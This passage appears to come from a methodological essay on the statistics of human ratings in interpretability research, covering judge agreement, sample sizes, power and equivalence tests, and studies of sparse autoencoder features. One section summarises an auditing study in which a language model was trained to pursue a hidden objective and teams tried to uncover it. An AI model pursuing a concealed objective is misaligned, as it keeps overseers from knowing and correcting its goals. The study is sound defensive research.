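Even with an LLM judge that has a correlation of 0.85, a team therefore needs more than a quarter of the human ratings it would need without one. The method also works for comparing two explanation methods if the team uses the difference between their ratings, and it can then correct for problems such as a model's bias toward long explanations. It only corrects averages, so it doesn't show which individual features the model got wrong. For labels on individual inputs, a team can instead use the model's guess as a prior. In *Beyond Top Activations*, this reduced the expected error from about 25% to 20% with three human judges.

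The features that people rate have to be chosen at random, because hand-picking clear ones would make the model's error look smaller than it is. Enough different people also have to rate them, since the correction only makes the model's average match the standards of whoever rated the sample. If the variance between judges is 0.02, as before, the standard error for a claim about people in general would be about 5 points with ten people rating 20 features each, and about 3.3 points with 40 people rating five each.

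## What have studies with few judges been able to show?

Few papers on explainable AI test their explanations on people. For *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Ashley Suh and three colleagues searched Scopus, a database of research papers, and found 18,254 on explainable AI. Only 253 of these used terms for human testing in the title or abstract. Three people read each of the 253 and concluded that 128, or 0.7% of the 18,254, had tested explanations on people. Suh had expected 30% to 40%, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, where the team works.

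The true share is almost certainly higher than Suh's team found. A paper counted only if its title or abstract had "human" or "user" just before a word such as "evaluation" or "feedback", so the search would miss one that mentioned expert raters. The survey by Pičulin and colleagues covered 607 papers with user studies, nearly five times as many as Suh's team found. An earlier survey of 300 papers from leading AI conferences, which Suh's team cites, put the share at one in five. The team replies that even a tenfold undercount would bring the share to only 7%. Reading a random 200 of the 18,001 papers that did not match the search would help show how large the undercount is. If none of the 200 had a human study, the share among all 18,001 would probably be below 1.5%.

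The search can also miss research on sparse autoencoders, because it required a word like "interpretable" next to "AI" or "machine learning". Neither *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* nor *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues, 2024) has such a phrase in its title or abstract, though people rated hundreds of features in both studies.

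Studies that test explanations on people are often small or leave out important details. Of the 128 papers, 13 don't give the number of participants, and several relied on two or three experts. Some studies simply asked people whether a method was explainable, or compared it with an obviously worse one.

The following table lists eight studies in which people judged features or their explanations.

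| Study | Judges | What they judged | Overlap | Blinding | Agreement reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues, 2023 | 1 author | Features and neurons | None | Yes | No |
| *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, 2024 | 5 for one language model, 7 for another | 342 features | None | Yes | No |
| *Jumping Ahead*, 2024 | 5 | 405 features | None | Yes | No |
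| Kissane and colleagues, 2024 | 2 authors, working together | 420 features | None (one joint verdict per feature) | Not described | No |
| *Sparse Feature Circuits*, 2024 | Number not given | Features and neurons | Not given | Not given | No |
| Paulo and Belrose, 2025 | 2 | 56 features | 40 features | Judges didn't know the right answers | Correlation of 0.87 |
| Zhou and colleagues, May 2026 | 4 people and 2 AI models | 100 features, each with three methods | Full, as described | Yes | Only for the judges' descriptions |
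| *From Input to Output*, September 2026 | 2 | 40 features | Full | Judges didn't see each other's answers | Kappas from 0.58 to 0.84 |

Only two of the eight studies report how well the judges' answers agreed, and each of those had two judges. The image study by Zimmermann and colleagues is a rare exception, with 30 people per feature.

### One judge

Bricken and colleagues used a rubric of up to 14 points. The median neuron scored 0, which means the judge couldn't even guess what it responded to. The median score for features, which the judge rated separately at different levels of activity, was 12. Bricken and colleagues consider features that score above 8 quite interpretable, but call this threshold very subjective.

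The conclusion that features are easier to interpret than neurons is fairly safe. One judge rated both, so the judge's strictness affected both. The judge could still have leaned towards features, perhaps after recognising neurons by their jumbled examples, but that leaning would have to be very large to explain the whole gap. In the earlier example with computer science students, leanings towards one method had a standard deviation of 4.5 points out of 100, or about 0.6 points on this rubric. Even if leanings here were five times as large, a gap of 12 points would be about four standard deviations.

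The claim that most features are interpretable is much less certain. If a second judge scored everything four points lower, with 0 still the minimum, the median for features would drop to 8. Only about half of them would then reach the threshold, so the claim might no longer hold. The median feature would still score higher than the median neuron, by 8 points, because neurons can't score below 0.

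A single judge can also compare different levels of the same feature's activity. Bricken and colleagues found that the judge's interpretations fitted strongly active examples better than weakly active ones.

The study doesn't show whether a second judge would have agreed, but other evidence supports the comparison. Bricken and colleagues had the language model Claude use explanations to predict which words a feature or neuron makes more likely. Claude was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, while guessing would have been right 50% of the time. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, other people rated how interpretable features and neurons from another language model were, on a scale from 0 to 100. Randomly chosen features averaged 52.8 and randomly chosen neurons 32.6.

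These people also found features easier to interpret than neurons, but the gap was much smaller, at 20% of the scale compared with 86% for Bricken's judge. The two studies used different models, autoencoders and scales, and one reports means while the other reports medians, so we can't say how much of the difference comes from the judges. Bricken's result is good evidence that features are easier to interpret than neurons, but we can't rely on it to predict how large a gap other people would find.

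### Two judges who decide together

Kissane and colleagues trained autoencoders on attention layers, the parts of a language model that move information from one word to another. Two of the authors looked at 30 random features from each of 14 autoencoders, leaving out features that were almost never active, and decided together whether each had a clear explanation. They required fairly strong evidence, such as a clear pattern in all 20 of the strongest examples and in a sample of weaker ones. Across the 12 layers of GPT-2 Small, the share of features they judged interpretable ranged from 60% to 97% and averaged 80%.

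A percentage from 30 features is imprecise. In layer 5, for example, 24 of the 30 features passed, which is 80%. The usual approximation gives the same 95% interval as for 30 people's answers, from 66% to 94%, but it is rough for small samples, so Kissane and colleagues used the exact Clopper–Pearson method. Its lower limit is the true rate $p_L$ at which 24 or more passes would happen only 2.5% of the time:

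$$\sum_{i=24}^{30} \binom{30}{i} p_L^{\,i}(1-p_L)^{30-i} = 0.025$$

The upper limit is the rate at which 24 or fewer passes would happen 2.5% of the time. The true share for that layer could be anywhere in the interval, which runs from 61.4% to 92.3%.

The study can't rank most of the layers. Layer 5 scored 80% and layer 6 scored 77%, a difference of one feature. But it is good evidence that the layers differ. If every layer had a true rate of 80%, the 12 results would vary this much in only about one study in a thousand. Layer 8, at 60%, is very probably worse than the three layers at 97%.

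The average for the whole model is more precise because it is based on 360 features. Of these, 288 passed, which gives a 95% interval of 76% to 84%. But this interval accounts only for the choice of features. Another pair of judges might be stricter or more lenient, and this study can't measure how much pairs differ. If they differed as much as the single judges in our earlier example, with a standard deviation of 14 points, the uncertainty would be about 28 points either way instead of 4.

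When two people discuss each feature and give a single verdict, the study statistically has one judge, though probably a more careful one than either person alone. The discussion may have caught mistakes, but it left no record of how often the two would have disagreed. If they had written down separate answers before talking, which takes almost no extra time, the 420 features would have given a better estimate of agreement than any in the table.

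### Several judges who never rate the same feature

*Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* used human judges to compare a new autoencoder design, called gated, with the standard one. Five judges rated 150 features from one language model, and seven rated 192 from the other, with one judge per feature. The study paired each gated feature with a standard one from the same part of the model, rated by the same judge, for a total of 171 pairs.

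We can't calculate agreement between judges who have rated no features in common. Suppose two judges rate separate sets of 30 features, and each says yes to 70%. Those ratings could come from judges who would agree on every feature if they rated the same ones, which would be a kappa of 1, or from judges who answer at random and would agree on only 58%, a kappa of 0.

Each judge rated a random sample of features, so a big enough difference between the judges' averages would be unlikely to come from luck. The researchers found weak evidence that some judges were stricter than others, but strictness cancels out within the pairs. Using many judges also limits the effect of any judge's leaning towards one design. If the judges were twelve different people whose leanings had a standard deviation of 0.1 on the 0-to-2 scale, accounting for them would widen the interval for the average difference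 by only about 7%.

The bigger problem is the number of features. The researchers counted no as 0, maybe as 1 and yes as 2. Gated features scored 0.13 higher on average, with a 90% interval from 0 to 0.26. Changing 6.5 of every hundred features from a no to a yes would make the same difference. The researchers tested only whether gated features were better, and the p-value was 0.060, just above the usual limit of 0.05.

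The interval lets us work out how large the study should have been. Half its width is 0.13, which is 1.645 standard errors, so the standard error is 0.079. Multiplying by $\sqrt{171}$ gives a standard deviation of about 1.03 for the differences within pairs. For 80% power in a one-sided test at the 5% level, the number of pairs is

$$N = \left(\frac{(1.645+0.842)\times 1.03}{0.13}\right)^2 \approx 390$$

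A two-sided test would need about 500 pairs. A study with 171 pairs has only about a 50% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.13, so a non-significant result is unsurprising whether or not gated features are slightly better.

The appendix contains a more interesting lead in its separate results for autoencoders trained on each model's attention layers, MLP layers (which process each token separately) and residual stream (which carries information from layer to layer). Gated features scored 0.40 higher on MLP layers (p = 0.003), 0.05 higher on attention layers and 0.07 lower on the residual stream.

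The result for MLP layers would still be significant after correcting for the three comparisons. But the largest of three estimates is usually too large, because chance partly determines which one is largest. A follow-up study of MLP layers alone might therefore plan for a true difference of 0.25, which needs about 105 pairs, fewer than the original study used.

### When "no significant difference" means similar

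The paper concludes that gated features are "at least comparable" to standard ones, and its abstract calls the two designs similarly interpretable. These claims need different evidence. A non-significant result alone supports neither, since a study with three features would also give a non-significant result.

To show that two methods are similar, researchers can use an equivalence test. Before collecting ratings, they choose a margin $\Delta$, the largest difference they would consider unimportant. They then test the hypothesis that the new method is worse by at least $\Delta$ and the hypothesis that it is better by at least $\Delta$. If they reject both at the 5% level, they conclude that the methods are equivalent within that margin. They can do this by checking whether the entire 90% confidence interval for the difference lies between $-\Delta$ and $+\Delta$.

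If the methods are truly equal and the differences have a standard deviation of $s$, the number of pairs needed for 80% power is

$$N = \left(\frac{(1.645+1.282)\,s}{\Delta}\right)^2$$

The table applies this to the gated autoencoders.

| Margin | Equivalent change per 100 features | Is the interval from 0 to 0.26 inside the margin? | Pairs needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5 go from no to yes | No | About 920 |
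| 0.2 | 10 go from no to yes | No | About 230 |
| 0.3 | 15 go from no to yes | Yes | About 100 |

Whether the two designs are "similarly interpretable" depends on whether a change in 15 features out of 100 counts as small. The researchers didn't set a margin in advance, and choosing one after seeing the interval would make it easy to get the desired answer.

"At least comparable" is a weaker claim, and the ratings support it better. It requires only that gated features are not worse by more than the margin, which statisticians call non-inferiority. The lower end of the interval is 0, so the ratings are evidence against gated features being even slightly worse. That may be enough for someone deciding whether to switch to the new design, which has other advantages.

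*Jumping Ahead*, a follow-up with several of the same authors, compared three designs using 81 autoencoders. Each of five judges rated one feature from every autoencoder, which gave 405 features, or 135 per design. The paper describes the designs as similarly interpretable. But if about 70% of features pass, the difference between two designs has a 95% interval of about 11 percentage points either way, and the true difference would have to be about 16 points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The study can rule out a dramatic loss of interpretability, but showing that two designs are within 5 points of each other would have required over 1,400 features per design.

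A much larger automated test in the same paper did find slight differences between the three designs' average scores. In that test, a language model explained 1,000 features from each of 154 autoencoders. The human study was too small to detect differences of that size, so the two results are consistent.

### Few judges who all rate the same features

Small panels are still in use. In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues had four people and two AI models judge three ways of generating images that show what a feature in an image model responds to. MACO adjusts an image directly until the feature is strongly active. DiffExplainer searches for a text prompt that makes an image generator produce suitable images. The researchers' own method, EnergyDPS, uses the feature's activity to steer the image generator without any text. The judges saw each method's images for 100 features without knowing which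 method had made them. They scored the images from 1 to 4 for how clearly they showed a common concept.

| Judge | MACO | DiffExplainer | EnergyDPS | EnergyDPS's lead over MACO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 2.77 | 1.77 | 2.90 | 0.13 |
| Person 2 | 1.97 | 1.85 | 2.31 | 0.34 |
| Person 3 | 1.02 | 2.24 | 3.57 | 2.55 |
| Person 4 | 2.31 | 1.31 | 2.73 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4 | 2.09 | 2.14 | 2.90 | 0.81 |
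| Gemini-3-flash-lite | 2.57 | 1.90 | 3.09 | 0.52 |

All six judges gave EnergyDPS the highest average, but a claim about people in general rests on a sample of only four people. If people were equally likely to prefer either method, all four would prefer the same one 12.5% of the time. The size of the lead is even less certain. It averages 0.86 points, but only 0.30 without person 3. A t-test on the four leads gives a 95% interval from about −0.9 to 2.7, and rating more features would barely narrow it.

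The ratings don't show which of the two older methods is better. Three of the four people preferred MACO, but person 3 strongly preferred DiffExplainer and gave MACO almost the lowest possible score. The AI models' ratings also conflicted.

The paper's summary doesn't match these results. The plain averages of the four people's scores are 2.02 for MACO and 1.79 for DiffExplainer, but the summary gives 1.92 and 1.95, which reverses their order. The people may have rated different numbers of features, so that some people's scores counted more than others in the summary. Zhou and colleagues published each person's averages, and more papers should do the same. A single average for all four people would have hidden both the reversal and person 3's unusual scores.

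Zhou and colleagues also measured how similar the judges' written descriptions were. The descriptions of EnergyDPS images varied least, which suggests that different judges saw similar concepts in them. This doesn't measure how much the judges agreed on the scores, but the researchers could calculate that from their existing data, since the judges are supposed to have rated the same images.

### When each person or team is one result

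Some studies test whether people can do something with interpretability tools, so each person or team provides only one result. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a language model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams, who didn't know what it was, to investigate the model. Three teams found the objective, using methods that included sparse autoencoders.

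Three successes among four teams are strong evidence that such an audit can succeed. A vague but complicated objective is hard to guess by luck, so even one success would have been informative. The result is very weak evidence of how often audits succeed, because the exact 95% interval for the success rate runs from about 19% to 99%. If 15 of 20 teams had succeeded, the interval would still run from about 51% to 91%. Larger teams wouldn't narrow it, because each team produces only one result.

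The study also can't show which tools determined whether a team succeeded. The unsuccessful team was the only one without access to the model's internals and training data, which is a plausible reason for its failure. But if access made no difference, that team would still have had a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed. All four teams also investigated the same model, so the result might not apply to a model with a better-hidden objective.

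*Sparse Feature Circuits* has a different sampling problem. It calls its judges crowdworkers, but they came from a Slack channel for machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, so their ratings don't show that anyone else would find the features clear.

These judges also rated the features that matter most for particular tasks. The 30 most important features for guessing people's professions from short biographies averaged 81.5 out of 100, far above the 52.8 for random features. The 30 most important for matching verbs to their subjects averaged 62.3. If ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points across features, an average over 30 features has a standard error of about 4.6 points. The result for professions would then be much too large to be due to luck in the choice of features, but the result for verbs might be due to luck. Neurons that mattered for the same tasks scored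 36.0 and 30.2, close to the 32.6 for random neurons.

### What a small study does well

The clearest results so far come from comparisons with large differences, such as features against neurons or the best layers against the worst. A small study can also disprove an explanation, because a single good counterexample is enough. Kissane and colleagues examined a feature that seemed to help the model predict "board" by copying. If a text has already mentioned a blackboard, the feature is active the next time "black" appears, and the model becomes more likely to continue with "board".

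One test ruled out a simpler explanation, that the feature is active whenever the model predicts "board". The researchers wrote a sentence about a student running her fingernails down a chalkboard and stopped it after "chalk". The model confidently predicted "board", but the feature was inactive. When they mentioned a chalkboard earlier in the sentence, the feature became active. This test didn't need a panel of judges, since anyone can repeat it on the model and get the same result.

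They also wrote a program to search a million tokens for places where their explanation predicted the feature would be active but it wasn't. It found 68, and the researchers checked all of them by hand. In many of these, an earlier passage gave the model a stronger reason to predict some other word. Because the program did the counting, the few people involved could focus on working out why the rule failed, which is what people do best.

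A small sample is also good for finding common problems. If 10% of explanations have a serious fault that a judge can recognise, a random sample of 30 has a 96% chance of including at least one faulty explanation. But if the judge finds none in 30, the true rate could still be as high as about 10%.

A few judges can also reveal unclear instructions. If 30% of judges would misread a rubric, the chance that at least one judge does so is 66% with three judges, 83% with five and 92% with seven. Reading the judges' written explanations is a good way to notice a misreading. *Sparse Feature Circuits* reports that its judges often described a feature by its topic, such as "text about politics", and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns. The paper suggests trying different instructions, and a team could do this with a handful of judges before paying for a larger study.
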